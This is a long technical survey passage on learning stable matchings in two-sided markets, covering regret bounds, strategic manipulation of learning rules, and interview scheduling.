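
With correct rankings, every client proposes to its first choice and gets her. Suppose instead that W has had too few trials with Nia and its optimistic estimate puts her above Pia. U and W both propose to Nia, who keeps W. U moves on to Oto, who drops V. V moves on to Nia, who drops W, and W goes to Pia. U and V have lost their first choices, but W still has Pia, its true first choice.

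W never gets to work with Nia, so its allowance for her never shrinks. As long as U and V rank the workers correctly, the same thing happens in every later round. Ranking a worker first does not guarantee a trial, and W's mistake harms U and V indefinitely without harming W. In a simulation of this market, the regret of U and V against their best stable partners grew in proportion to time.

The resulting matching is stable under the true preferences, but it is the stable matching that clients like least. Deferred acceptance still gives the proposers their best stable matching under the rankings they submit. When those rankings are deliberately optimistic, that matching may be the proposers' worst stable matching under their true preferences.

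Kong and Li avoided this problem in 2023 with a procedure in which clients explore until they are confident of their entire ranking, and only then start proposing. Regret against the best stable partner grows with log n, even though nobody knows the gap in advance.

### How many trials a full ranking takes

Learning an entire ranking with confidence can take a very long time. Suppose there are ten workers and ten clients, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the smallest gap between two workers in any client's ranking is 0.1, and the platform accepts a 5 per cent chance of error.

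If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, no two workers can change places. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of h results between 0 and 1 is off by more than 0.05 to

2 × exp(−2 × h × 0.05²) = 2 × exp(−0.005h).

There are 100 pairs, so each may have a 0.05 per cent chance of error. Setting the expression equal to 0.0005 gives h = ln(4,000)/0.005, or about 1,660 trials per pair. Each client can try one worker per round, so the exploration phase takes about 16,600 rounds. That is more than three centuries at one round a week, or less than twelve days on a platform for one-minute tasks.

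The number of trials needed depends far more on the size of the gap than on the level of confidence. Cutting the permitted error to 0.5 per cent raises it from 1,660 to about 2,120 per pair, while halving the gap raises it to about 6,640. If the workers also have to learn about the clients, with gaps of the same size, the original 1,660 rises to about 1,800.

The calculation is also conservative. Each client's ranking is correct if it places every worker in the right order relative to the next one down, which makes 90 comparisons in all. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to those comparisons reduces the requirement to about 750 trials per pair. Both figures assume that every client can have a worker in every round, which is not true where trial places are scarce.

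### Why some mistakes do no harm

A stable matching requires much less than ten correct rankings. The matching was stable despite W's permanent mistake about Nia, and a client that ranks two workers in the wrong order does no harm if both would turn it down.

Hosseini, Roy and Zhang (2024), in *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work*, used this to reduce the number of trials. They first showed that it matters which side proposes. Suppose two clients, F and G, both prefer Rae to Sol, while Rae prefers F and Sol prefers G. The only stable matching pairs F with Rae and G with Sol. Now suppose F mistakenly ranks Sol first. If the clients propose, F asks Sol and G asks Rae. Both proposals are accepted, but F and Rae form a blocking pair. If the workers propose, Rae asks F and Sol asks G. Each client gets only one offer, so F never has to compare Rae with Sol, and the matching is stable.

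A matching is stable if every client prefers its own partner to all the workers who would leave their partners for it. Hosseini and colleagues call the pairs involved in these comparisons the envy set. In their procedure, workers make offers to clients. A client with two offers tries both workers until it is confident which is better, then rejects the other. It never tries a worker who makes it no offer, and it needs no trials if it receives only one offer.

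The number of trials is then roughly proportional to the size of the envy set divided by Δ², whereas the simpler method requires trials of every pair. In a market with ten participants on each side, the envy set contains at most 91 of the 100 pairs, and usually far fewer. If workers' rankings are random, the workers make fewer than 30 offers in total, on average, before everyone has a partner.

This saving leaves clients worse off, because a procedure in which workers propose leads to the stable matching that is worst for clients. Hosseini and colleagues ran 200 simulated markets with 20 participants on each side. Their procedure reached a stable matching more often than methods that sampled all pairs equally, but clients' regret, measured against their best stable partners, was higher than when clients proposed.

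A platform can also certify that a matching is stable while some comparisons on both sides of the market remain unsettled. *Islands of Stability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies platforms that learn only which of two partners did better, not their scores. Its method treats every unsettled comparison as a tie and looks for a "super-stable" matching, in which no two people who aren't matched to each other both like each other at least as much as their own partners. Such a matching remains stable however the unsettled comparisons turn out, so the platform can stop testing. If none exists, the platform must settle more comparisons and look again.

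Pagare, Bandyopadhyay and Juneja (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, worked out the limit of such savings in markets with only one stable matching. For the case where only clients learn, they derived the minimum number of trials any reliable procedure needs, and a procedure that attains it as the permitted chance of error approaches zero. The procedure finds the client whose current match is least certain, then tries that client with either its apparent partner or the worker most likely to form a blocking pair with it. The minimum depends on the individual gaps that could upset the matching, so a tiny gap between two irrelevant workers doesn't increase it.

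For the case where both sides have to learn, Pagare and colleagues give a lower bound and a procedure that came close to it in experiments, but they do not prove that the procedure attains it. Their analysis also shows that a final pair may not need a trial at all. For example, suppose two clients and two workers form two couples, both of them mutual first choices. Once trials show that both members of one couple prefer each other to the members of the other couple, no blocking pair is possible, whatever the other two think of each other.

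### Measuring how unstable a match is

All these requirements grow without limit as Δ shrinks. If a client values two workers almost equally, it may take a huge number of trials to prevent a blocking pair whose members would gain almost nothing. For markets where partners can pay each other, *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues, 2021) introduced subset instability, a measure that takes the size of the gain into account.

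Subset instability is the most that any group of participants could add to their current total payoff by matching only among themselves. It is zero exactly when the outcome is stable in Shapley and Shubik's sense. It also equals the smallest total subsidy that would persuade everybody to accept the current outcome.

In Becker's example, there are two workers and two clients, with types 1 and 2 on each side, and a pair's output is the product of its types. Suppose poor estimates lead a platform to choose the mixed pairs, each of which produces 2 and splits it equally. The two type 2 participants receive 2 in total but could produce 4 together, so subset instability is 2. A subsidy of 1 to each of them would keep them in their current pairs.

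Now suppose that the platform pairs workers and clients of the same type but gets the payments slightly wrong. The type 2 worker receives 1.4 and her client 2.6, while the type 1 worker and client receive 0.5 each. The type 2 worker and the type 1 client together have 1.9 and could produce 2, so they form a blocking pair, but subset instability is only 0.1. A test that only checks for a blocking pair would not distinguish the two outcomes.

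The measure also removes the need to know the smallest gap. If a platform chooses an outcome that is stable under its estimates, and every estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, a group can gain at most 0.02 per member by leaving, because each member's present payoff may be 0.01 lower than estimated and the alternative 0.01 higher. Jagadeesan and colleagues add up subset instability over time and treat the total as the platform's regret. With optimistic estimates, this total grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and they prove that no method can do much better in general. The square root grows faster than a logarithm, but the guarantee holds even when some workers are nearly identical.

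### Learning without a platform

Many markets have no platform to rotate the clients or compute a matching, but Liu and colleagues showed that exploring and then committing still works. Each client first approaches the workers in a random order, many times over. The clients then run deferred acceptance themselves. Each approaches the best worker who has not yet turned it down, and stays with the worker it ends up with.

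Collisions make the first stage slower. With ten clients and ten workers, the chance that no other client approaches the same worker in a given round is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. A client that every worker ranks last gets a trial only when this happens, so it needs about two and a half times as many rounds to collect the same information as it would without collisions.

Even this procedure requires the clients to change stages together. *Trial-and-Error Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Shah, Ferguson and Marden, 2024) presents a procedure that needs no coordination, for a market where neither side knows its preferences. Each client remembers a usual worker and the payoff it gets from her. While it is "content", it nearly always returns to her, but occasionally it tries someone at random. If the new worker gives a higher payoff, the client becomes "hopeful" and tries her once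 more. If the payoff is the same again, she becomes its usual worker. If the usual worker's payoff drops, perhaps because she has accepted someone else, the client becomes "watchful". If the payoff is low again, the client becomes "discontent", gives her up and waits, experimenting now and then, until a worker accepts it. Workers follow similar rules, staying with their usual client until a new one approaches.

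Shah and colleagues proved that if experiments are rare enough, the matching is stable at any sufficiently late date with a probability as close to one as desired. It cannot remain stable forever, because the experiments never stop. Like Chen and Hu's result, this one shows that random moves eventually lead to a stable matching but leaves open how long that takes. It also requires each client to see its payoffs without noise, because the client's rule depends on whether a payoff is exactly the same as before. With noisy results, an unlucky week would look like a rejection.

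In a market without a platform, people can also miss a better match when someone leaves unannounced. *Decentralized Dynamic Stable Matching* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two clients, P and Q, who both prefer Tia to Uli. Tia prefers P and Uli prefers Q, so P works with Tia and Q with Uli. If P leaves the market, Q should move to Tia, but Uli goes on accepting Q as before, so Q has no sign that P has left. Q can find out only by approaching Tia, which wastes a round if P is still there.

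Chen and colleagues solve this by making the checks less and less frequent. The participants compute a matching, keep it for about twice as long as the previous cycle took, then recompute it. The number of checks therefore grows only logarithmically with time.

### The best guarantees so far

When neither side knows its preferences, Chen and colleagues count the rounds in which the actual matching differs from the one that is best for the clients. With K workers and T rounds, the expected number is at most of the order of

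t* + (K⁴/Δ²) × log T,

where t* is the time of the last arrival or departure. The previous bound for such markets grew with T to the power 1 − 1/K, apart from logarithmic factors. With ten workers, this is T to the power 0.9, which is hardly slower than time itself.

The new bound is a large theoretical improvement, but it is less useful in practice. With ten workers and a gap of 0.1, the factor multiplying the logarithm is a million, not counting constants the formula omits. If people never stop coming and going, t* grows with T and the bound gives no guarantee.

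Stronger guarantees are possible when all workers rank the clients the same way, for example because they all prefer the client that pays most. Economists call this case serial dictatorship, since the top client can have any worker it wants, the second can have anyone else, and so on. Such a market has only one stable matching. Wang and Li (2024), in *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship*, designed a procedure that follows this order. The top client explores as if it were alone in the market. The second explores among the workers the first is not using at the time, and the rest follow in turn. Once the top client settles on a worker, the second client's best remaining option stops changing.

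With N clients and K workers, each client's regret is at most of the order of

(N/Δ² + K/Δ) × log T.

Wang and Li's bound matches a lower bound that Sankararaman and colleagues proved in 2021, so no procedure can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Kong and Li's bound, which applies to any set of preferences, is on the order of (K/Δ²) × log T. The two bounds differ most when workers greatly outnumber clients. With ten clients, 1,000 workers and a gap of 0.1, the factor multiplying log T is 11,000 in Wang and Li's bound and 100,000 in Kong and Li's.

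Regret keeps growing in all these markets, even if slowly. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (2026) studies markets where participants can also hold a limited number of interviews, in which case regret need not keep growing.

### When the value of a match emerges slowly

The bandit models assume that each round gives a fresh, unbiased reading of a fixed value. But a new employee may take months to become productive, so an early trial can understate the match's value. In *Learn to Match*, Zong, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market, Learn2Match, to test learning methods under these conditions.

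In each period, participants without a partner can propose interviews and accept at most one. Workers can then propose a match to any client that has interviewed them, and the client accepts or refuses. Finally, either member of a pair can end the match. Only pairs that stay together receive a payoff for the period. Each participant has several hidden characteristics, and the value of a match depends on how well the partners' characteristics fit together. In the main setting, a new pair benefits from only half of each other's characteristics, apart from noise. This share rises to 73 per cent after one period together and 95 per cent after three.

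Zong and colleagues compared two methods. The first, a version of explore-then-commit, rotates through all the pairs, records their payoffs when they first match, and then runs deferred acceptance. The second is PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Each participant starts without a strategy and adjusts its behaviour over many simulated markets to increase its total payoff. The small market had five participants on each side and lasted 200 periods, and the large one had 20 on each side and lasted 600.

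Reinforcement learning produced higher total payoffs and lower regret in both markets. It did so even in a version of the small market with almost no noise and no delay, which should have suited the other method. In that version, it roughly halved the regret on both sides.

Reinforcement learning was worse than exploring and committing at finding the stable matching. Zong and colleagues also calculated, in each period, how much value the market would lose if it adopted the matching that looked stable under current beliefs instead of the truly stable one. Without noise, this loss added up to about 400 for reinforcement learning and almost nothing for exploring and committing. Reinforcement learning also did worse on this measure in the main setting. The participants trained by reinforcement learning interviewed only a few possible partners and then stayed with a promising one for a long time.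 They benefited from the growing value of a long match but never learned much about most of the alternatives.

The comparison favours reinforcement learning in one respect, because its participants had practised on many similar markets, while the other method began each market with no prior experience. The other method also judged every pair on its first period together, when half the value was still hidden. A method that explored systematically but gave each trial a few more periods might do better than either, and Zong and colleagues propose combining the two methods' strengths.

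## Manipulating the learning phase

The regret guarantees for repeated trials assume that every client follows the prescribed learning rule. A client that expects the others to follow it may do better by breaking it. Roth's theorem on honest proposers doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single report. In a learning market, a client acts many times, and each action affects which workers the others get to try and therefore what they know when they next choose.

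The theorem covers a platform that explores and then commits. The platform decides who tries whom, and each client submits one ranking at the end, so Liu and colleagues could conclude that clients should report their current estimates. The theorem is not enough when clients submit a new ranking in every round, because a client could misreport in one round to exploit somebody else's mistake in a later one.

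### What a lone deviator can gain on a platform

Suppose a platform runs client-proposing deferred acceptance in every round, and all clients but one rank workers by their optimistic estimates. Liu and colleagues proved that, whatever rankings the remaining client submits, the number of rounds in which it gets a worker better than its best stable partner grows at most logarithmically with n.

A matching that gives the deviator such a worker cannot be stable under the true preferences, and at least one of its blocking pairs must involve another client. If every blocking pair involved the deviator, letting blocking pairs form one at a time, in a suitable order, would lead to a stable matching without ever making the deviator worse off. In that stable matching, the deviator would still have a worker it prefers to its best stable partner, which is impossible.

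The other client in the blocking pair therefore has a worse worker than it could get. Since the platform's matching is stable under the submitted rankings, this client must have ranked the worse worker higher by mistake. It is working with the worker it overrates, so each repetition gives it another result and reduces its optimism. If the gap between the two workers is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the client is expected to repeat one such mistake at most 5 + 6 log n times in the first n rounds. This bound is about 46 for the first thousand rounds and 88 for the first million.

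This limit uses the deviator's best stable partner as the benchmark, whereas optimistic rankings only guarantee a client its worst one. Liu and colleagues left open whether a client can get its best stable partner instead of its worst by breaking the rule. Their market of clients U, V and W suggests that it can. There, W wrongly ranks Nia above Pia and never gets to try Nia, so U works with Oto instead of its first choice, Nia. Suppose U reports Pia, its last choice, as its first. U then gets Pia, V gets Oto, and W gets Nia and starts to learn that she is worth less than Pia. Once W ranks the two correctly, U can go back to its honest ranking and get Nia. W's allowance for Nia slowly grows again, so U has to repeat the false report now and then. The number of rounds this takes grows only logarithmically, while the benefit grows in proportion to time.

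### Three clients without a platform

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, designed a rule for clients that have no platform to coordinate them. Each client sees who worked for whom in the previous round. It rules out every worker who was matched with a client the worker prefers to it, then approaches the remaining worker with the highest optimistic estimate. With a small probability it instead approaches the same worker as last time, because clients that all react at once can repeat the same cycle of approaches forever. If everyone follows the rule, the chance that the matching is unstable shrinks towards zero.

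When all workers rank the clients alike, a client that deviates alone gains at most an amount that grows with log T, where T is the number of rounds. It loses every conflict with higher-ranked clients, so it cannot influence them. It gets a worker better than its stable partner only when a higher-ranked client has recently made a mistake.

Workers who rank the clients differently give a deviator much more room, as in this market:

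| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | Fay | Hal | Gus |
| Client 2 | Gus | Fay | Hal |
| Client 3 | Fay | Hal | Gus |
| Fay | Client 2 | Client 1 | Client 3 |
| Gus | Client 3 | Client 2 | Client 1 |
| Hal | Client 3 | Client 1 | Client 2 |

The only stable matching pairs client 1 with Fay, client 2 with Gus and client 3 with Hal. Client 3 would rather have Fay, who likes it least. It can get her one round in three by approaching Gus, Hal and Fay in turn:

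| Round | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works with Fay | Approaches Gus, loses to client 3 | Works with Gus |
| 2 | Approaches Fay, loses to client 2 | Works with Fay | Works with Hal |
| 3 | Approaches Gus, loses to client 2 | Works with Gus | Works with Fay |

In round 1, client 3 takes Gus from client 2. So in round 2, client 2 crosses Gus off and goes to its second choice, Fay, who prefers it to client 1. In round 3, client 1 crosses off Fay, because client 2 had her, and Hal, because client 3 had him, which leaves only Gus. Client 2 also returns to Gus, whom nobody had in round 2, so client 3 finds Fay alone. In round 4, client 1 sees that Fay was with a client she likes less than client 1 and goes back to her, but by then client 3 has moved on to Gus and the cycle starts again.

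Clients 1 and 2 don't recover even if they rank all three workers perfectly, because the rule makes them expect each round to repeat the last, and client 3 keeps changing places. Client 1 therefore stays away from Fay in the round when it would have won her from client 3. It works in only one round out of three, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

The same trick would fail on a platform. If client 3 reported Gus as its first choice, deferred acceptance would match client 3 with Gus, client 2 with Fay, and client 1 with Hal. When client 3 then reported Fay as its first choice, the platform would start over with the new rankings, and client 1 would propose to Fay and keep her.

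Without the random repeats, client 3 would gain if Fay and Gus together were worth more than twice as much as Hal. With values of 10 for Fay, 4 for Hal and 3 for Gus, it would earn 17 every three rounds instead of 12. The repeats sometimes disrupt this cycle. If clients repeat their last approach with probability 0.1, the proof by Liu, Ruan and colleagues shows that client 3 still gets Fay in at least 60 per cent of the rounds in which it approaches her, apart from a number of failures that grows only with log T. Because that is a fifth of all rounds, client 3's gain grows in proportion to time if Fay is worth more than five times as much as Hal, even if it earns nothing in the other rounds.

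Client 3 also has to let its victims learn. In the strategy used for the proof, it occasionally stays with Gus in round 2 and leaves Hal free. Otherwise client 2 might wrongly rank Hal above Fay and never correct the mistake, because it would lose to client 3 whenever it approached Hal. Client 2 would then not push client 1 away from Fay.

### Building the learning into deferred acceptance

In Kong and Li's 2023 procedure, nobody proposes until everybody has signalled that they are confident of their rankings, which allows a simpler manipulation. Kong and Li (2024), in *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility*, point out that a client whose best stable partner is its least preferred worker can gain by never giving the signal. If three workers are worth 9, 6 and 3 to the client, exploring forever earns it an average of 6 a round, compared with 3 after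 settling. The other clients then never form a stable matching.

Their new procedure removes the common starting point by having clients learn within each step of deferred acceptance. A client tries the workers on its list in rotation until it is confident which one is best. It reports this worker to the platform and stays with her unless a client she prefers also claims her. If one does, it deletes her from its list and goes back to exploring the rest. A client that is still exploring also deletes any worker claimed by a client she prefers, since it could not keep her. The procedure works for workers who can serve several clients at once, and regret against the best stable partner still grows with log T. However, the protection comes with a weaker regret guarantee. With ten clients and ten workers who serve one client each, the factor multiplying log T in the guarantee is about a hundred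 times larger than for the 2023 procedure, if the relevant gaps are the same.

Kong and Li proved that no client can get a better final worker by misreporting, provided the others follow the procedure. They consider two kinds of misreport:

- A client may name a worker who is not the best on its list. This amounts to submitting a false ranking to deferred acceptance, so Roth's theorem applies.
- A client may know its best worker but report that it is still unsure. This amounts to joining deferred acceptance late. The order in which clients propose doesn't affect the result, so the client ends up with the same worker.

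Both arguments cover only the final match, not what the client earns before it. A client that never stops exploring has no final match but can still profit. Suppose clients J, L and M face workers Ivy, Ned and Sue. J ranks them Ivy, Sue, Ned; L ranks them Ivy, Ned, Sue; and M ranks them Ned, Ivy, Sue. Ivy prefers M to J and J to L, while Ned prefers L to M and M to J. If everyone is honest, J takes Ivy from L, L takes Ned from M, and M takes Ivy from J, leaving J with Sue.

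If J keeps reporting that it is unsure, L claims Ivy, M claims Ned, and neither ever has to give up its claim. The platform keeps sending J to Ivy in one round out of three, and she takes J over L each time. J spends another third with Sue and sits out the last third because it has deleted Ned. If Ivy is worth 9 to J and Sue 3, J earns an average of 4 a round instead of the 3 it would get by settling with Sue. The platform cannot safely set a deadline because it doesn't know how small J's gaps are, so it can't tell stalling from slow learning.

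The theorem also does not cover clients that coordinate their misreports or clients that ignore the worker assigned to them. The second case matters for the version without a platform, where each client has to carry out its own rotation.

*Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* uses a much weaker definition of incentive compatibility. A rule is incentive compatible for one side of the market if the market converges to that side's best stable matching when everybody follows the rule. The definition doesn't compare a deviator's payoff with what it would have earned by following the rule. If there is only one stable matching, every rule that converges to a stable matching satisfies the definition, and so would the rule that client 3 exploited.

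When there are several stable matchings, the rules in that paper can fail the test because the market may settle on one that isn't best for the side in question. This doesn't prove that anyone can gain by deviating, but there is some reason to expect that the workers, who receive the proposals, can. Earlier work on known preferences found that the receiving side can sometimes improve its final matches by strategically rejecting proposers, whereas the prescribed rule lets workers reject everyone only to correct mistakes in their own rankings.

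### When partners play against each other

So far, a worker's value to a client has been a fixed number observed with noise. In *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback*, Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025) instead let matched partners play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither side knows the payoffs at first.

In one of their examples, a client can match with one of two workers, here called Roy and Tess. The client and Roy each choose one of two actions, and the client gains 1 if they choose the same one and loses 1 if they don't. If both play well, they choose at random and the client averages 0. With Tess, the client has an action that earns it 1 whatever she does, so it should prefer her. But if Roy always chose the same action, the client could earn 1 from him as well. Its average result with Roy therefore depends on how the two have played,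 and may be a poor guide to his worth as a partner.

Jackson and Watts had defined a matching equilibrium for known payoffs as one in which nobody would rather be alone, neither partner can gain by changing actions, and no two people who aren't matched to each other would both get more by pairing up and playing their own game well. To learn such an outcome, Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis have participants record the results of each combination of actions and add an allowance for uncertainty. Each participant uses these optimistic figures to calculate the most it could guarantee itself with each possible partner, then ranks the partners by that amount. The platform runs deferred acceptance on the rankings, and the matched partners play the strategies that secure those guarantees.

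The measure of regret extends the stabilizing subsidy of Jagadeesan and colleagues, which must now also bring everyone up to the value of the game with their present partner. Suppose a single pair would rather play than be alone, and the game is worth 0 to both. If their current strategies give one of them an average of 0.3 and the other −0.3, the loser needs a subsidy of 0.3. With p clients, a workers, and m and k actions on the two sides, the total over T rounds is at most of the order of

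√(T × p × a × m × k),

apart from logarithmic factors. Giving both sides three actions instead of one triples the bound.

The proof assumes that participants report their rankings honestly. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis suggest that a platform could enforce this by observing the payoffs and running the algorithm itself. They also simulated 50 random markets in which one side knew all the payoffs, saw the other side's strategies in advance and chose the best response. The total subsidy still grew sublinearly over time, although in larger markets it was higher than when both sides followed the algorithm. These simulations don't show whether one participant could profit by deviating alone, because a whole side deviates at once and the subsidy doesn't measure what that side earns.

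The zero-sum assumption also fits poorly with the markets that motivate the model. In ride-hailing, one of the examples, drivers choose how fast to drive and passengers choose how much to tip. A good ride can benefit both, which a zero-sum game cannot represent. The model also leaves out the moral hazard of hidden effort, because partners see each other's actions.

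## Interviews before a final match

An interview is a short trial, lasting an hour or an afternoon, compared with a month for a medical rotation. In most of the models below, one or both sides learn from it exactly what a match would be worth to them. But each interview takes time or money, so people usually have to settle on final matches before they have met most of their possible partners. A definition of stability then has to specify how people value partners they have never met.

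### Stable given the interviews held

Babaioff, Gil and Romm (2026), in *Efficient Interview Scheduling for Stable Matching*, use a definition called interim stability, which they take from earlier work by Ashlagi and colleagues. People value a partner they have interviewed at whatever the interview revealed, and anyone else at the value they expected beforehand. A matching is interim stable if it meets two conditions:

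- every matched pair has had an interview;
- there is no blocking pair, given these values.

Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, so everyone expects 5 from a stranger. Amy has met only client 1. She values client 1 at 7, and client 1 values her at 6. Dan has met only client 2. He values client 2 at 8, and client 2 values him at 7. Matching these two pairs is interim stable, because all four value their partner at more than the 5 they expect from a stranger. But if Amy and client 2 had met, they might have valued each other at 9, which would make them a blocking pair under full information. The chance that at least one of the two pairs who never met would block is about 16 per cent.

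Interim stability also does not account for the option of holding one more interview. Amy could meet client 2 and stay with client 1 if the meeting went badly. There is a 9 per cent chance that she and client 2 would both want to switch, and she would then gain 1.5 on average, so her expected gain from the interview is about 0.135. She would want the interview if it cost her less than that, even though the matching is interim stable.

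### Where two interviews per worker come from

Babaioff and colleagues find an interim stable matching by adding interviews to deferred acceptance. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Take the first worker on the list who has no match and still has a client that hasn't rejected her.
2. Among the clients that haven't rejected her, find the one she currently values most. If several tie, choose the one that values its present worker least, counting a vacancy as the lowest value.
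3. If the two have not met, the client interviews her and both update their values. If the client already values its present worker more than it expects to value her, it rejects her without an interview.
4. If they have met, she proposes. The client keeps the worker it values more and rejects the other.

Suppose Bea and Carl face three clients and again expect 5 from each. Bea meets client 1 and values it at only 3, so she meets client 2, values it at 8 and proposes. Client 2 values her at 4 but has nobody else, so it holds her offer. Carl then meets client 1, which is free, values it at 6 and proposes. The procedure ends after three of the six possible interviews. If both free clients had disappointed Carl, he would have turned to client 2, which would have interviewed him in the hope of replacing Bea.

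The result is interim stable in any market, for the same reason that ordinary deferred acceptance is stable, but the number of interviews depends on how similar people look beforehand. Suppose every worker expects the same from every client, and every client expects the same from every worker. A worker then interviews with another client after a disappointing interview and proposes after a good one. Babaioff and colleagues assume that each interview has an even chance of exceeding expectations, so a worker needs two interviews on average to find a client she likes. While many clients are still free, that client has a vacancy and accepts her. If only one interview in five exceeded expectations, the same reasoning would give an average of five interviews.

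Eventually few clients are free, and a late worker may displace an earlier one, who has to start interviewing again. Babaioff and colleagues proved that these chains of displacement stay short. With n workers and at least as many clients, the expected total is 2n interviews plus a term of order log³ n, with logarithms to base 2. This term becomes negligible in very large markets, but the proven bound is weak for smaller ones. With 1,000 workers and 1,000 clients, the bound on the last phase is 990,000 interviews, nearly every possible pair. In simulations, though, workers averaged close to two interviews each, even in very small markets.

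Babaioff and colleagues also proved that a procedure that never holds more than 2n − 2 interviews cannot guarantee interim stability. With so few interviews, some worker and some client may each have had only one interview, a disappointing one with somebody else. Each then expects more from the other than from their present partner, so they block. The result applies to the maximum number of interviews, so it doesn't rule out a procedure with an average below two.

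### When people do not look alike

If clients expect the same from every worker, but workers have different expectations of different clients, the guarantee weakens to an average of at most four interviews per client. A client stops interviewing once an interview pleasantly surprises both sides, and each interview has a one-in-four chance of doing so. The total can be large when clients outnumber workers. With ten workers and 100 clients, the bound is 400 interviews, or an average of 40 per worker.

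This argument fails when clients also have favorites beforehand, because a client that has found a good worker may still want to meet one with a better reputation. The procedure still reaches an interim stable matching, but nobody has proved that a fixed average number of interviews per person is enough. In simulations where everyone on each side had the same expectations about who was best on the other, the average seemed to stay bounded.

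Ashlagi and colleagues studied markets of this kind in 2025. According to Babaioff and colleagues' summary of the results, if everyone on each side ranks the other side the same way beforehand, a procedure that chooses each interview based on earlier ones needs on the order of log² n interviews per person, with high probability. For markets where workers and clients fall into tiers, Ashlagi and colleagues also designed a method that fixes all the interviews in advance and needs on the order of log³ n per person.

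Fixing the list in advance makes scheduling much easier, but some interviews will turn out to be unnecessary. Ignoring constants, log³ n is about 1,000 with 1,000 people on each side, so the guarantee is no better than interviewing everyone. With a million people on each side, it is about 8,000. The gap between this bound and two interviews does not measure how many extra interviews planning ahead requires, because the two results apply to different kinds of market.

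### Holding interviews at the same time

Waiting for the result of each interview before choosing the next is slow. With 1,000 workers and one interview a day, 2,000 interviews would take more than five years. Babaioff and colleagues therefore designed a second version of their procedure for markets where people look alike before interviews. It holds back a small group of workers, about 10 log n when each side has n people. In each round, every unmatched worker outside this group interviews with a different free client, and the workers who like what they find propose. Once all the workers outside the group are matched, the procedure handles the held-back workers one at a time.

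The expected number of rounds is on the order of log³ n, and the average number of interviews per worker is still about two. If there are at least 10 log n more clients than workers, nobody needs to be held back. About half the remaining workers find a match in each round, so the expected number of rounds is at most 4 + log n. For 1,000 workers and 1,100 clients, this bound is about 14 rounds.

A clearing house could use either version only to schedule interviews, then run ordinary deferred acceptance on the results. Babaioff and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this also gives an interim stable matching without further interviews.

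### Interviews in a repeated market

Interviews can also help in the bandit models, where each result is noisy and the market matches people again in every round. In *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews*, each client can interview two workers per round before making an offer to one of them. In the version with a coordinator, deferred acceptance on everyone's current estimates determines who gets the offer. Each client uses the other interview to rotate through all the workers.

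The rotation lets a client learn about one worker while it works with another, so regret no longer has to grow with the logarithm of time. As the client's estimates improve, mistakes become rare so quickly that their expected total is finite. For example, with ten workers and rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a client's estimate of a given worker is off by more than 0.05 in at most about 4,000 rounds on average, however long the market lasts.

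With n clients, m workers and a smallest relevant gap of Δ, each client's regret against its best stable partner is at most of the order of

nm²/Δ².

This bound doesn't grow with time, and it holds even if workers also have to learn their preferences. No procedure can improve on it by more than a factor of about m. However, regret doesn't include the cost of the interviews, which never stop. If each one had even a small fixed cost, the total would grow in proportion to time.

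Without a coordinator, a worker may have to correct an earlier mistake by turning down every offer. Suppose clients 1 and 2 both prefer Zoe to Yan, while Zoe prefers client 1 and Yan prefers client 2. A few misleading interviews lead Zoe to choose client 2, and client 1 settles for Yan. Zoe later discovers her mistake, but client 1 has no reason to approach her again. If she refuses client 2 and stays visibly idle for a round, client 2 moves on to Yan. Yan then drops client 1, and client 1 returns to Zoe.

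The guarantees are much weaker in this setting. With ten clients, ten workers and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 100,000 with a coordinator, ignoring constants. If clients see only which workers are idle and use that signal to coordinate, the bound rises to 100 million, measured against their worst stable partner. If clients do not coordinate, the procedure for general markets uses a third interview per round, and the bound has more than 140,000 digits. This last bound does not grow with time, but it is too large to be useful for a real market.

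### Why it matters who else interviews a worker

So far, clients and workers have followed a prescribed schedule. In *Interviewing in Two-Sided Matching Markets*, Lee and Schwarz (2009) let clients choose whom to interview. All clients choose at the same time and pay for their interviews, and client-proposing deferred acceptance then determines who gets hired. Everyone looks alike before the interviews, but some workers turn out to be so unsuitable that no client would hire a worker it hasn't interviewed.

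A client prefers to interview workers who have few other interviews, because those workers are more likely to accept its offer. It also matters which other clients interview them. In one example, four clients each interview two workers, and every worker has two interviews. Each worker has a 90 per cent chance of being suitable for a given client. Hiring a suitable worker is worth 1 to the client, and hiring an unsuitable one is worth −10.

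| | Linked lists | Shared lists |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 interviews | Workers 1 and 2 | Workers 1 and 2 |
| Client 2 interviews | Workers 2 and 3 | Workers 1 and 2 |
| Client 3 interviews | Workers 3 and 4 | Workers 3 and 4 |
| Client 4 interviews | Workers 4 and 1 | Workers 3 and 4 |
| Chance that a client hires nobody | 14% | 5% |
| Expected profit before interview costs | 0.86 | 0.95 |

With shared lists, client 1 can lose worker 1 only to client 2. Client 2 then no longer needs anyone, so client 1 can match with worker 2. With linked lists, client 1 can lose both workers, worker 1 to client 4 and worker 2 to client 2.

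Lee and Schwarz call the shared arrangement perfect overlap, meaning that any two clients with one interviewee in common have all of them in common. They compared symmetric arrangements, in which every client and worker has the same number of interviews and all the clients are in equivalent positions. Among these, perfect overlap minimizes unemployment if the chance that a worker is unsuitable is small enough. In their simulations with a 10 per cent chance of unsuitability and five interviews each, 1.6 per cent of clients hired nobody under perfect overlap, compared with about 5 per cent when the lists were linked across a much larger group and 10 per cent when clients in a market of 100 chose their interviewees at random.

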